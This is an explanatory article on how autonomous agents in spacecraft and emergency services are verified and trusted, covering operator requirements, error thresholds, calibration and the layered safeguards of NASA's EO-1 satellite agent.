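# Trust and Verification of Autonomous Agents in Space Operations, Disaster Response and Other Critical Work

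## What agents do in critical work, and what it means to trust and verify them

An autonomous agent is software that receives goals and chooses its own actions to reach them, alone or with other agents. Such agents have steered satellites and planned drives for a rover on Mars. Others listen to emergency calls or draw up patrol schedules for security forces, and researchers are building agents that map damage after floods and earthquakes. A mistake can mean losing a spacecraft or sending help to the wrong street, so users need good reasons to rely on an agent. Engineers look for those reasons by checking the software before and during use. Psychologists study how people come to depend on a machine, and when they do so too much or too little.

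### From command sequences to agents

Most spacecraft follow command sequences. To photograph a flooded river, for example, engineers write a list for the satellite: at 10:02 turn toward the river, at 10:05 switch on the camera, at 10:06 take the picture, at 10:07 switch the camera off. They check the list and send it up, and the satellite carries it out line by line. If cloud covers the river at 10:06, the satellite takes the picture anyway. If a spacecraft departs seriously from the planned sequence, it typically abandons the list and waits in a safe state until engineers send a new one.

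An agent on the same satellite would instead receive the goal of taking a clear picture of the river today while keeping the battery above a set level, and it would work out the commands itself. When it finds cloud, it gives up that picture, looks for the next pass over the river and moves other jobs to make room. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference by saying that people tell an autonomous system what to achieve, and the system decides how. Most of the difficulties in this field arise because the agent's commands don't exist until the agent creates them, so no engineer has read them all beforehand, as one would have with the fixed sequence.

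NASA (2021), the US space agency, defines autonomy as the ability to achieve goals while operating independently of external control, whereas automation needs a preplanned set of instructions. A robot on an assembly line may run all day without help, but Leahy and colleagues class it as automated because its designers control the surroundings so tightly that they can predict every move. Autonomy does not require artificial intelligence, though many agents use it.

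Autonomy also comes in degrees. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, distinguish seven levels, from a system whose operator does everything to one that never needs a person. The levels in between differ mainly in what the human must keep doing. Partial autonomy requires the operator to watch throughout and be ready to step in at once. Conditional autonomy lets the operator look away but still requires them to answer a call for help. High autonomy lets the operator leave the system alone within stated circumstances. The paper separates level from scope, the number of functions the system handles by itself, and observes that designers often trade one against the other. An agent that only picks which pictures to send home might safely run unwatched, while the same agent with control of the thrusters might need a person's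 approval for every burn.

For most of the space age, people on the ground made nearly all the decisions, and Pecheur (2000), in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, still described the tasks left to software as rudimentary. NASA had already tested greater autonomy in May 1999, when a program named Remote Agent controlled the probe Deep Space One for about two days. From 2003 an agent on the Earth-observing satellite EO-1 chose some of its own science targets, and it kept working for more than twelve years. Adoption remained uneven, however. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2020) records that neither NASA's largest missions nor those it selects by competition regularly used autonomous functions that had already worked in flight. Progress has been faster recently. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory announced in *NASA's Perseverance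 Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) that the rover had driven 210 metres and then 246 metres in December 2025 along routes planned by an AI model. In July 2026 the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) reported that a neural network had controlled a small satellite's orientation in orbit without human intervention.

### Three families of agent

Planners and rule-based agents work from knowledge that engineers have written down. The engineers model what each instrument on the spacecraft needs, what each command changes, and which states cannot occur together. A planner searches that model for a series of actions that reaches the goal. If two actions conflict, for instance because both need the same memory, it changes the plan and checks again until no conflicts remain, as the agent on board EO-1 did. A rule-based agent has explicit goals and beliefs, with rules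 that connect them. If its goal is a picture of a river, and it believes that the sky is clear and the battery is full, it turns the spacecraft and takes the picture.

Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, favour agents with explicit reasons because an investigator can examine such an agent to find out why it chose a course of action. They argue that people care what ordinary software does and when, but with an agent they often need to know why as well. They give the example of two speeding cars, one of which has the speed limit wrong while the other has judged that speeding is the best way to avoid a crash. Both cars break the same rule, but they need very different repairs.

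Learned controllers get their behaviour from training instead. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, trained a neural network to turn InnoCube, a satellite of 4.2 kilograms. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in a simulation, receives a numerical score for the result and adjusts itself to raise the score. In orbit the network took in readings such as the pointing error and the rotation rate, and once a second it set a torque for each of three reaction wheels, flywheels that turn the craft by changing their own spin. InnoCube's standard controller does the same job with a formula, which is in essence

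torque = −k_p × (pointing error) − k_d × (rotation rate).

The first term pushes the craft toward its target, and the second slows it down so that it does not swing past. An engineer can use the two constants, k_p and k_d, to calculate how the satellite will respond. The network instead has a mass of internal weights that mean little individually. Neural networks also tend to perform well within the range of cases they trained on and poorly outside it, as Djebko and colleagues acknowledge. To address this, they varied the simulated satellite's resistance to turning about each axis by up to 15 percent during training, hoping the real satellite would fall within that range.

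Language-model agents are the newest family. A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to continue a text, and it becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it call tools. The model writes a request, such as a database query. The program runs the query and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing its next request, and this repeats until the model has an answer. *GeoFaham* (Danish, Hacheme and colleagues, 2026) describes a disaster-mapping system that works this way, with one coordinating model that divides a question among four specialist agents. An operator can state the goal in plain words, and the agent can attempt tasks that no engineer prepared it for. However, its bad answers are written as fluently as its sound ones. *GeoFaham* lists errors that leave no visible trace, including a wrong outline of the disaster area, satellite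 images from outside the period of the event, and distances calculated in a coordinate system unsuited to measuring them. In each case the code can run without an error message.

### Working conditions in space and in disasters

Brat and Jonsson, writing on the validation of autonomous systems for space, write that spacecraft are an obvious place for agents because they are far away, communication is scarce and direct control is costly, but that missions are also so risky and expensive that the people in charge are reluctant to try anything new and hard to understand.

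*Safe Agents in Space*, by Tran, Chien and colleagues on the team behind the EO-1 agent, gives about eight chances a day to communicate with a satellite in low orbit. InnoCube's passes over its ground station lasted twelve minutes at most. Eight passes of that length would give the operator 96 minutes of contact a day, less than 7 percent of the time. Some deep-space missions communicate with Earth once a week or less. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres away, so a radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to travel between the planets, and a driver on Earth would see a rock in the rover's path only after that delay. A craft needs autonomy when it must react faster than its link to Earth allows.

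Engineers also have limited knowledge of how a spacecraft behaves. Tran and colleagues point out that spacecraft contain thousands of components, many of them one of a kind, whose behaviour is hard to characterise. Shortly before launch, InnoCube's makers learned that they should keep its reaction wheels out of a band of low speeds, where the estimates of wheel speed could go wrong, and they had to redesign the learned controller to account for this. After launch, operators have only the data that the spacecraft's sensors collect and its radio can transmit. InnoCube could not continuously and accurately measure which way it was pointing, so the team judged the controller by how far the satellite had turned from its starting orientation.

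Computing power is also limited. An average spacecraft processor of the mid-2000s ran 25 million instructions a second with 128 megabytes of memory, according to Tran and colleagues, and InnoCube's attitude computer has 256 kilobytes. A large language model would fit on neither, and the one that planned Perseverance's drives ran on Earth before the commands were sent. Failures are also hard to recover from. A typical mission costs hundreds of millions of dollars, nobody can go out to repair the spacecraft, and a replacement may have to wait years if the planets rarely line up for a launch.

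In a disaster, by contrast, people are present and in a hurry, though communication may be poor. Data arrive late, cloud hides the ground, and street photographs come out dark or blurred. *RAPIDMap* (2026) describes four damage-mapping agents, one of which only diagnoses degraded images and improves them under constraints meant to preserve the evidence of damage. Each flood or earthquake also affects different roads and buildings, and conditions change while responders work. The crisis agent in *Zero-Shot Satellite Image Retrieval through Joint Embeddings* (2026) revises its flood plan for Valencia when warnings of heavy rain come in, much as the satellite agent replans when it meets cloud.

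Emergency staff may have only minutes to decide, which leaves little time to check a map. In much of the Global South, as Danish and colleagues note, technical expertise and computing resources can also be limited, so there may be nobody able to recognise a wrong map. A spacecraft can usually stop and wait for instructions when its situation is unclear, but in a flood a late answer can do as much harm as a wrong one. When an uncrewed probe fails, its owners bear the loss, while an error in a disaster harms members of the public who never agreed to rely on an agent and may not know that one was involved.

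### Trust, and the evidence for it

The operator of an agent is the person or team that gives it tasks, watches it and is responsible for what it does. Trust is the operator's willingness to rely on the agent when a mistake would have consequences. Researchers have disagreed over whether to call this an attitude or an intention. Lee and See's much-cited review, *Trust in automation*, treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) treat it as an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Trust Us* connects the two by proposing that people weigh their attitude against the risk they perceive to decide what they intend to do, so an operator can think highly of the satellite agent and still refuse to let it fire the thrusters.

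An agent's trustworthiness is how far it deserves reliance, judged by evidence, and people can trust it too much or too little. Lee and See describe both errors. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a malfunctioning navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground, while operators at paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) argues that a space agent needs more than sound engineering, because crews and mission teams will not adopt it unless it also gives them a sense of assurance. That sense is needed for adoption, but it does not show that the agent is trustworthy, since the crew of the *Royal Majesty* had it too.

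Evidence of trustworthiness comes largely from verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, which NASA's systems engineering guidance describes as showing that the product complies with each "shall" statement. Validation checks whether the system does what its users need in the real setting. Suppose the specification says that an agent's camera shall never stay on for more than ten minutes and that every picture shall be sharp. An agent that met both requirements but delivered each picture a day after rescue boats needed it would pass verification but fail validation.

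Certification is a formal decision by an authority that a system meets set requirements for a stated use. Fisher and colleagues note that the assessment is legal rather than scientific, and that most of the standards they surveyed in 2020 had little to offer on autonomy or uncertainty. Many autonomous systems are never certified. In a survey of developers, *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) found that only 24 percent of the systems had gone through certification, though just 41 people answered the question. Rules for AI agents, the newest family, are at an earlier stage. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, was still collecting basic information on how to develop and deploy agents securely, according to *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute.

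### Why ordinary software assurance falls short

Engineers usually verify software by running scenarios, in which they feed the program prepared inputs and compare its outputs with the ones they expect. This suits a command sequence, since each sequence is already a scenario and a person chooses when to start it. Pecheur explains that an agent runs its own loop from sensing to action, so testers have a harder time steering it into the situation they want to examine. An agent also has to contain a response to every combination of events that might occur, whereas with command sequences, experts on the ground handled the unusual ones.

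A satellite agent whose choice depends on just 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the sky is clear or a heater is on, can face 2^30 combinations, slightly more than a billion. Testing them all at one a minute would take about 2,000 years. Even that understates the task, because the parts of an agent run side by side and the same inputs can produce different behaviour depending on which part goes first. A timing fault of this sort never appeared in a year of ground tests, then halted Remote Agent within hours of its taking control. Engineers also cannot rely on a spare, their standard protection against hardware failure, because software fails through design errors and an identical backup will tend to fail in the same place.

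Faster computers help with a long list of cases, but not with cases missing from the list. Leahy and colleagues describe "unknown unknowns", features of the world that nobody anticipated when the system was designed, so no model of the world can include them. An agent may meet them because conditions have changed, because someone has moved it to a new setting, or because its own actions have altered its surroundings. There may not even be a defined right answer in such a case. We expect a human to do something reasonable, but Leahy and colleagues doubt that engineers yet know how to write "reasonable" as a testable requirement. Learned behaviour adds another gap. Lin and Logsdon (2026), in *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, a poster from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, warn that evidence about a trained model does not automatically carry over to the whole system around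 it.

Checking takes up about 80 percent of project time on a conventional spacecraft, against 20 percent for design, by NASA's estimate, and doing more of it will not be enough to verify an autonomous agent. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement that vehicles have fewer than one accident per million hours of driving. If accidents occur at random and at a constant rate, the vehicles would have to drive about three million hours without an accident to show with 95 percent confidence that they meet the requirement. That would take one vehicle, driving day and night, more than 340 years. A fleet would finish sooner, but it would put unverified vehicles among the public in the meantime. Operators therefore have to decide much earlier, using indirect evidence such as proofs about a model of the agent, tests in a simulator, and a record of good behaviour on easier tasks. This evidence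 might be ample for an agent that sorts pictures but far too thin for the same agent when it controls the thrusters, so anyone who puts an agent to critical work has to judge how much reliance each kind of evidence justifies.

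## Finding out what operators and emergency services require

Engineers cannot validate an agent until they know what its users need, and users seldom state those needs in a form that anyone can check. Bensch, Bensch and Nilsson interviewed three astronauts and twelve spaceflight experts about voice assistants for future crews (*Advancing Intelligent Personal Assistants for Human Spaceflight*). One engineer told them that in space operations things have to work "ten times out of ten". Ten trials would be a weak test of this requirement. An agent that fails one time in five would still get through all ten without a failure about 11 percent of the time, and no number of trials can show that an agent never fails.

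A testable requirement states the task, the conditions, what counts as a failure, how often users will tolerate one and how sure they want to be. For an assistant that guides repairs, engineers might write: "With no link to Earth and normal cabin noise, the assistant shall read out the correct step for at least 99 percent of requests, shown with 95 percent confidence." The condition about the link comes from the interviews, where participants insisted that an assistant must work offline on Mars or behind the Moon. Engineers can work out the size of the test from this requirement. An assistant that is right exactly 99 percent of the time has a 0.99^n chance of answering n requests without an error. That chance first falls below 5 percent at n = 299, so 299 correct answers in a row would be enough. Users can also challenge a requirement this specific. Someone may point out that on a spacewalk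 a wrong step is far worse than silence, and the engineers then know to set separate limits for wrong steps and for silence.

### What astronauts and flight controllers ask for

For *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) sent a survey to 73 people in NASA's astronaut office and 50 in its office for analog astronauts, who live through simulated missions on Earth. Twenty-five completed it in the summer of 2025. Respondents chose how much authority an AI system should have when it runs life support, makes routine checks, repairs a failed carbon dioxide scrubber while the backup works, or responds to a hole in the hull.

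Nobody favoured a fully autonomous system. The most popular role was an assistant that carries out commands under supervision, and nearly everyone wanted a human to be able to override it at all times. Up to 84 percent, depending on the situation, wanted its decisions to be fully explainable. Most wanted it to be more than 99 percent error-free, including 92 percent in one of the more serious situations. Respondents would accept more risk in scientific experiments than in life support, navigation or emergencies.

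With 25 answers from a group of 123, the margin of error is about 17.6 percentage points either way, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. The survey therefore shows roughly what astronauts want but is too imprecise to set a threshold. The 99 percent figure must also specify what is being counted. An agent that checks the cabin air once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day, so at 99 percent accuracy it would still make about 14 mistakes daily. Some participants also pointed out that a full explanation may not be feasible in real time. Anderson suggests studying an agent that gives a short reason when it acts and keeps a detailed log for later, which would give engineers two requirements that they can test separately.

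In *Columbus Ground Systems*, Hartmann, Patsch and colleagues (2025) studied the flight controllers near Munich who monitor and command Columbus, Europe's laboratory on the International Space Station. They shadowed controllers at work, then interviewed 12 of the 14 certified for the post and one who had recently left it. The monitoring software can't access the day's schedule, so it raises an alarm even when a controller opens a valve as planned. Controllers have to sort these expected alarms from real faults, and they reported missing some out-of-limit readings. They saw the benefit of software that predicts how the laboratory's systems will behave, but doubted that its predictions would be reliable or take account of context. Some wanted an AI assistant to keep track of interrupted tasks, while others worried that one would be complex to build.

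A questionnaire about trust would probably never have revealed the valve problem. That problem leads directly to a requirement: the agent shall raise no alarm for a change that the schedule predicts, and shall raise one if the predicted change does not occur.

Air traffic controllers have long relied on decision tools. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), an ethnographic study of controllers in the UK, describes how they keep refining their sense of when to trust a tool. The follow-up study, *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026), reports that they learn the unusual cases in which a tool needs checking, compare it with their other tools when in doubt, and train never to rely on tools alone. For them, an agent that makes slightly more errors in familiar places may be more useful than one that makes fewer errors but could make them anywhere. Engineers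 should therefore require that operators can learn to recognise an agent's failures and have a second source of information to check it against.

Users also have views on how much an agent may decide. Veyrié and Kebir (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, held structured workshops with expert controllers to settle which tasks automation may take, when it may take or return them, how far ahead it must show its planned actions, and which actions it must explain. For deep-space crews, *Space AI* (2025) recommends automating well-understood routine actions within preset limits and leaving irreversible decisions to people. Kevin Murphy, NASA's acting chief AI officer, said in TechTarget's *GenAI's role in a return trek to the moon and beyond* that humans have the final say because AI cannot be held responsible for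 safety.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) shows a mock-up interface that reflects several of these wishes. A spacecraft operator states a preference, such as saving fuel, and sees the expected trajectories for several courses of action. The operator can also set the safety and mission limits, reorder them by priority or switch them off. But spacecraft have flight rules, which are fixed operating limits that no command may break. A requirements document therefore has to say which limits an operator may change or switch off and which must never appear among the adjustable settings.

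The table turns some common wishes into requirements that engineers can test. The wording and numbers on the right are illustrative.

| What users say | A version that engineers can test |
|---|---|
| It must be reliable | In stated conditions, at least 99 percent of its diagnoses match the cause that specialists later confirm, shown with 95 percent confidence |
| It must be predictable | It displays its planned path before moving, and the craft stays within 5 metres of that path |
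| It must explain itself | After reading its reason, 9 in 10 operators can say correctly what it would do if one named reading changed |
| We must be able to switch it off | Once an operator presses the override, it sends no command after the first second, in any operating mode |
| It must respect flight rules | It sends no command that would break a listed rule, whatever goal the operator has set |

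Operators can often state their requirements better after seeing an agent at work. *Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025) proposes feeding the AI data from past missions so that operators can judge its responses, and explaining its behaviour through mechanisms they already understand. *LLMSat* (2024), which describes an agent built around a language model, recommends that operators work with such an agent long before launch to learn how it responds to instructions.

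### What emergency services will hand over

Recent surveys in the United States have asked staff at 911 emergency call centres where AI should start. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December on the answers of 740 emergency communications professionals. They would begin with routine work, such as transcribing calls, handling non-emergency calls and translating, and they broadly agreed that AI will never replace human public safety workers. According to the survey, 42 percent of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI. Because that figure includes centres that are still comparing products, it is better evidence of interest than of use.

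A year earlier, 1,379 public safety professionals answered a survey by NENA, the 911 profession's association, and Carbyne, which sells technology to call centres. EMS1's *AI seen as lifeline as 911 centers report rising burnout* (2025) reports that 86 percent were at least somewhat comfortable with AI assisting in call taking. Their top priorities were translation and automated triage, in which software judges how urgent a call is. Only 4 percent of centres used automated screening, so most respondents were judging a tool their centre did not have. Priorities also differ between centres. The emergency call centre for Orleans Parish, Louisiana, reported in NTIA's *Improving 911 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* that it had started with 911 calls about road accidents because it wanted a quick return on its investment.

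Nearly everyone wants a human in charge, but that could mean anything from approving every action to reading a report once a month. Mark43, which sells software to police forces, reported that 79 percent of law enforcement respondents called human oversight of AI essential. Intrado (2026), which supplies 911 technology, is more specific, requiring that no AI system dispatch help, close an incident or make any other real-world decision without explicit human authorisation. Testers can check this by trying to make the agent dispatch an ambulance without approval.

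Public alerts are a harder case, because staff already use tools that their employers forbid. The news site Grist reported in October 2026 that most emergency management agencies bar employees from using generative AI, but experts told its reporter that unofficial use is common, often through personal accounts. One county manager had published an inaccurate storm graphic from a chatbot. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in Ingham County, Michigan, would let a chatbot draft an alert but would keep control of sending it. A ban that staff ignore gives an agency no say in how they use the tool, while under Dale's rule a named person at least decides whether to send the draft. The rule works only if that person can recognise a bad draft, and the experts doubted that an inexperienced manager in a hurry could.

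Grist's example also shows how to turn the idea of a good alert into a checklist. A New Mexico county had warned that the water was rising and told people to evacuate, without naming the sender, the flooded place or the people who should go. Jeannette Sutton, who researches disaster warnings, had an AI model revise the alert. The new version named the county, told people to leave for higher ground and keep out of floodwater, and pointed them to a source of updates. Where the model did not have the location, it left a blank for the manager to fill. An agency could require each of these elements, including a blank for any missing location, and check a draft against the list in seconds.

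Rapid-mapping services already have formal rules for quality control. The Copernicus Emergency Management Service, run by the European Union, produces maps from satellite images within hours or days of a disaster. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) explains that both the provider and an independent body check the maps from such services. They check thematic accuracy, such as whether an area marked as flooded really was, and positional accuracy, which is whether the map puts the area in the right place. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, added a section on quality control to the Copernicus user manual to make the process more transparent.

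These rules give an agent's developers a ready-made but imperfect standard. *Quality Check of Crisis Maps Produced over Five Years by Copernicus EMS* (Spasenovic and Carrion, 2019) notes that map quality sometimes falls below expectations because the service has to deliver on time. Human analysts already trade accuracy for speed, and users have to decide how far an agent may do the same.

### Which error is worse

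Deciding which failures are acceptable comes before setting any threshold. The team behind the EO-1 satellite's agent was willing to let it miss some observations but not endanger the spacecraft. For crisis maps, Angelidis and colleagues judge that a confident wrong map does more harm than a late map or none, because declining a request loses only minutes, while a wrong map can lead to deaths.

Users can put a number on the difference by saying how many declined requests they would accept to avoid one wrong map. Suppose, as an illustration, that they say 50. A declined request then costs 1 unit, because an analyst has to draw the map instead, a wrong map costs 50, and a correct map costs nothing. If the agent's chance of being wrong is p, answering costs 50p on average and declining costs 1. Answering is cheaper when 50p < 1, so the agent should answer only when p is below 1/50, or 2 percent.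 In general,

answer only if p < (cost of declining) ÷ (cost of a wrong answer).

The ratio will vary between requests. If responders need only a rough idea of which district to survey first, a wrong map may do little more harm than no map. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold rises to 100 percent and the agent should always answer. A map used to decide where a helicopter lands might need a threshold far below 2 percent. Angelidis and colleagues leave it to the service that will use the maps to set these numbers.

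The same calculation explains why spacecraft teams treat safety differently. If losing the satellite were as bad as missing 100,000 pictures, the agent could act only when its chance of causing the loss was below 1 in 100,000. As with the vehicles that would have to drive for centuries, no mission could run enough trials to show that the risk is this low, so engineers set fixed limits on what the agent may do and look for ways to prove that it stays within them.

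An acceptance test can, by contrast, check a threshold of 2 percent. Testers give the agent archived requests for which analysts have already produced checked maps, and count the errors among the requests it chooses to answer. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2 percent of answers are wrong, they need 149 answers without an error, or 236 with at most one. The requests should come from many disasters, since 149 maps of one flood would share the same river and similar weather. The test must also require the agent to answer a minimum share of requests, or an agent that declined everything would pass.

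An agent should decline to answer some requests. Angelidis and colleagues list physical reasons why satellite data may not support an answer: cloud or smoke covers the area, no satellite has passed since the event, the image is too coarse to show the object, or the sensor cannot detect it, as with an ordinary camera at night. Testers can build such cases and require the agent to decline them.

All this assumes that the agent's stated chance of error is close to the true one. In another example with invented numbers, an agent receives 1,000 requests. It gets 3 maps wrong on the 900 easy ones. The other 100 show flooded streets between tall buildings, and it would get 10 of those wrong if it answered. A well-calibrated agent, one whose stated chances of error match how often it is wrong, would estimate its risk at 10 percent on the hard maps and decline them. Its users would lose 3 × 50 + 100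 = 250 units. An overconfident agent that states a 1 percent risk for every map would answer them all, and its users would lose 13 × 50 = 650 units.

Yet the overconfident agent is wrong on only 1.3 percent of its answers, so it meets the 2 percent limit. That rate is also so close to the 1 percent it stated that testers would hardly suspect a problem. The fault appears only when testers count errors separately for each kind of scene. A requirement should therefore set the limit for each condition that users care about, such as dense cities, night or heavy cloud, and testers need enough requests of each kind to check it. None of the twelve benchmark studies that Angelidis and colleagues reviewed measured whether agents' stated confidence was accurate.

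### Vendors' measures and missing voices

Even a precise requirement can measure the wrong thing. Suppliers of call-answering agents tend to report how much work the software removes. A summary from NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, credits AI tools with cutting non-emergency call volume by up to 40 percent at one centre and by an average of 36 percent at another. In Craighead County, Arkansas, an agent that handled non-emergency calls cut dispatchers' load of such calls by 56 percent in a month. Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* reports that the agent had also told some early callers who had been in car crashes to file a report online, although the county always sends an officer to a crash. Each of those mistakes would have increased the reported reduction, because the call never reached a dispatcher.

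Dispatchers welcomed the hours saved, but they also needed every caller who required an officer to get one. The system transfers callers who use words such as "emergency", "breathing" or "fire", and someone reporting a dented car may use none of them. A better measure would be the share of calls needing a person that reached one, and how quickly they did. KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls* describes rules for a similar assistant in Snohomish County, Washington, that come closer to this. The assistant must transfer emergencies to a human dispatcher immediately, and callers may ask for a human at any time.

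Surveys by vendors can mislead in a similar way. Verizon (2026) reported that over 77 percent of public safety respondents named "resilience and reliability" as their main operational requirement. Verizon sells communication networks and presented the figure as a demand for reliable networks. The figure is not evidence of what responders want from an AI agent, because they were not asked about that.

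Engineers also miss requirements when they don't consult everyone affected. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) lists what different groups stand to lose when a space agent fails. Operators answer for the mission, regulators risk public trust, and insurers risk their company's money. Scientists need results that will hold up under scrutiny. An agent that deletes dull pictures to save radio time might satisfy operators but leave scientists unable to say how the remaining pictures differ from the deleted ones. If consulted, scientists could ask for a record of every deletion and a random sample of the deleted pictures.

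The emergency-service surveys above questioned staff, but the people at risk are mostly callers. Some agencies failed to persuade even their staff. In Syracuse, New York, for example, a public employees' union sued the local government over an AI service that answered non-emergency calls. Ramos's *Governing AI in emergency communications* describes panels in May 2025 that included both community members and police professionals. Participants worried about system failures, software misinterpreting critical information, and whether people in a crisis would trust a computerised voice. The software may also understand some callers better than others, and Seattle's fire department apparently never completed a recommended review of this before using AI on live medical calls, according to NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*. A requirement that protected these callers would set the same maximum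 rate of missed emergencies for people with strong accents, people who need a translator and people too distressed to speak clearly, and would make testers report each group's rate separately.

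## Analysing hazards and limiting what the agent may do

An agent cannot follow an instruction such as "do not endanger the spacecraft" until engineers have worked out which commands would endanger it, and in what circumstances. This work, called hazard analysis, produces a list of dangerous situations and, for each one, limits that software or people can enforce. NASA's Autonomous Sciencecraft, the agent on the satellite EO-1, is a good example to examine in full because its makers published its design, its safety review and some of its code. It began as a six-month demonstration. Chien (2022) reports in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy* that it was later the mission's main operations software, from 2004 to 2017.

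### How the EO-1 agent was built

The EO-1 satellite had been in orbit for more than two years when engineers added the agent, so they placed it on top of the existing flight software. In *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, Cichy, Chien and colleagues describe a stack in which each layer checks the one above it.

At the top, a planner called CASPER scheduled activities such as photographing a volcano, using a model of the satellite's power, memory and operating limits. It needed tens of minutes to respond to a change. Below it, an executive called SCL turned each activity into commands, often dozens, and reacted within seconds. Before sending a command, the executive checked that the satellite was in the right state for it. It also checked that there was enough power and battery charge, as *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien,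 Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) explains. The planner could predict that the next day's pictures would overfill the data recorder, while the executive, which mostly tracked the present, was better placed to detect that a cover was still open.

A small program called the software bridge then passed the commands to the flight software, which treated them the same as commands from the ground. The flight software's fault protection rejected dangerous commands from any source. If the satellite got into a dangerous state anyway, fault protection put it into a safe mode and waited for engineers. The team knew fault protection was not foolproof, so it wanted the upper layers never to send a dangerous command.

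The bridge also gave ground staff a single place to cut the agent off. They could block all of its commands or shut down the agent software in part or completely, and the flight software would keep running. The agent ran on the satellite's second processor, which belonged to the data recorder, so it did not use the main computer.

An off switch on the ground works only while the satellite is in contact. With eight ten-minute contacts a day, EO-1 was out of contact for an average of 170 minutes at a time, and its Hyperion camera could overheat after 19 minutes. Staff could use the bridge to stop an agent that kept making poor choices, but only the layers on board could protect the camera between contacts.

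### Turning operating rules into a model

The planner and the executive could respect only the limits in their models. To build these models, the team read mission reports to find out which activities a goal required, then searched the formal operating procedures for limits on them. The 19-minute limit came from these procedures, as did a 60-minute limit for the satellite's other main camera. The team also read the list of conditions that triggered fault protection, reasoning that normal operation should never set it off.

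Next, the team had the planner produce command sequences for requests that ground staff had already handled, and compared the two versions. If two commands came in a different order, the model might lack a rule about which had to come first. The team also replayed data from the satellite through the agent's software to check its predictions against what had happened. Engineers and operators with three years' experience of EO-1 then reviewed the models together.

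Comparisons like these can reveal only the rules that past requests involved, and documents can be incomplete. Chien, Sherwood and colleagues mention in *Lessons Learned from Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* a fault response that the team found only by reading the flight software's code, because the available documentation had left it out.

### The safety review

Specialists in each part of the satellite, such as guidance, power and the data recorder, read a description of the agent and of every command it could issue. They listed the ways it might harm the satellite, more than 80 by Chien's count. For each hazard, they asked what ground procedures, the planner, the executive and the flight software could each do about it. According to Tran and colleagues, the team adopted every safeguard that took reasonable effort and scheduled it for testing. The published analysis of two hazards is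 reworded here.

| Layer | An instrument overheats because it stays on too long | An instrument is exposed to the sun |
|---|---|---|
| Ground procedures | Staff find the switch-off command that follows each switch-on and check that the gap is within the limit | Staff check the satellite's orientation for all periods when a cover is open |
| Planner | Each observation includes a switch-on and a switch-off within the limit | The satellite turns only while the covers are closed; at other times the instruments point at Earth |
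| Executive | A rule times the instrument and switches it off if it stays on too long | The script for a turn cannot run while a cover is open |
| Flight software | Fault protection shuts the instrument down | Fault protection enters safe mode if a cover is open and the satellite points near the sun |

Tran and colleagues explain that, to prevent overheating, fault protection measured Hyperion's temperature, whereas the planner and the executive counted minutes. If someone had typed 91 instead of 19 into both models, the planner and the executive would have let the camera run for an hour and a half, but the rising temperature would still have triggered a shutdown.

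The safeguards against sunlight are less independent, because the planner, the executive and fault protection all need to know whether the cover is open. A sensor that wrongly reported a closed cover could make all three fail. Hyperion's cover supplied two readings, one for whether it was open or closed and another for how far it had opened. A check that compared both would be less likely to accept a false report.

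### Generated checks and shared mistakes

The EO-1 team used a program to generate some of the executive's checks from the planner's model. Where the model recorded that an activity used a resource, the program wrote a check that enough of it was available. Where an activity required the satellite to be in a certain state, the program wrote a check for that state, and where the model put activities in order, it wrote code to enforce that order. For example, the data recorder could hold 63 files, so before each recording the generated check added the number of new files to the number already stored and blocked the recording if the total was above 63.

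Generated checks keep the layers consistent, since nobody has to remember to change a limit in two places. They also catch problems that arise after planning, such as a recorder that may have filled up in the hours since the plan was made. But if the model is wrong, the checks will be wrong in the same way.

An example that Cichy and colleagues published shows how this can happen. According to their text and the comments in the code, the camera's cover must be open to calibrate Hyperion, but the planner's model and the generated check both require it to be closed. The comments may be wrong, and the satellite may have worked correctly. If the model was wrong, however, the planner would have scheduled the calibration with the cover closed, and the executive would have confirmed that it was closed and gone ahead. Only a person who compared the code with its comments could have noticed the error.

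Some invented numbers show how much shared mistakes matter. Suppose the planner and the executive each miss one dangerous command in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same command one time in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses come from errors in a shared model, which both layers always miss together. The chance that both fail is then

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011,

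or about one in 900. A third check generated from the same model would improve this only to about one in 1,000, because the shared errors would pass through it too. Incorrect models did turn out to be the most common cause of the agent's problems in flight.

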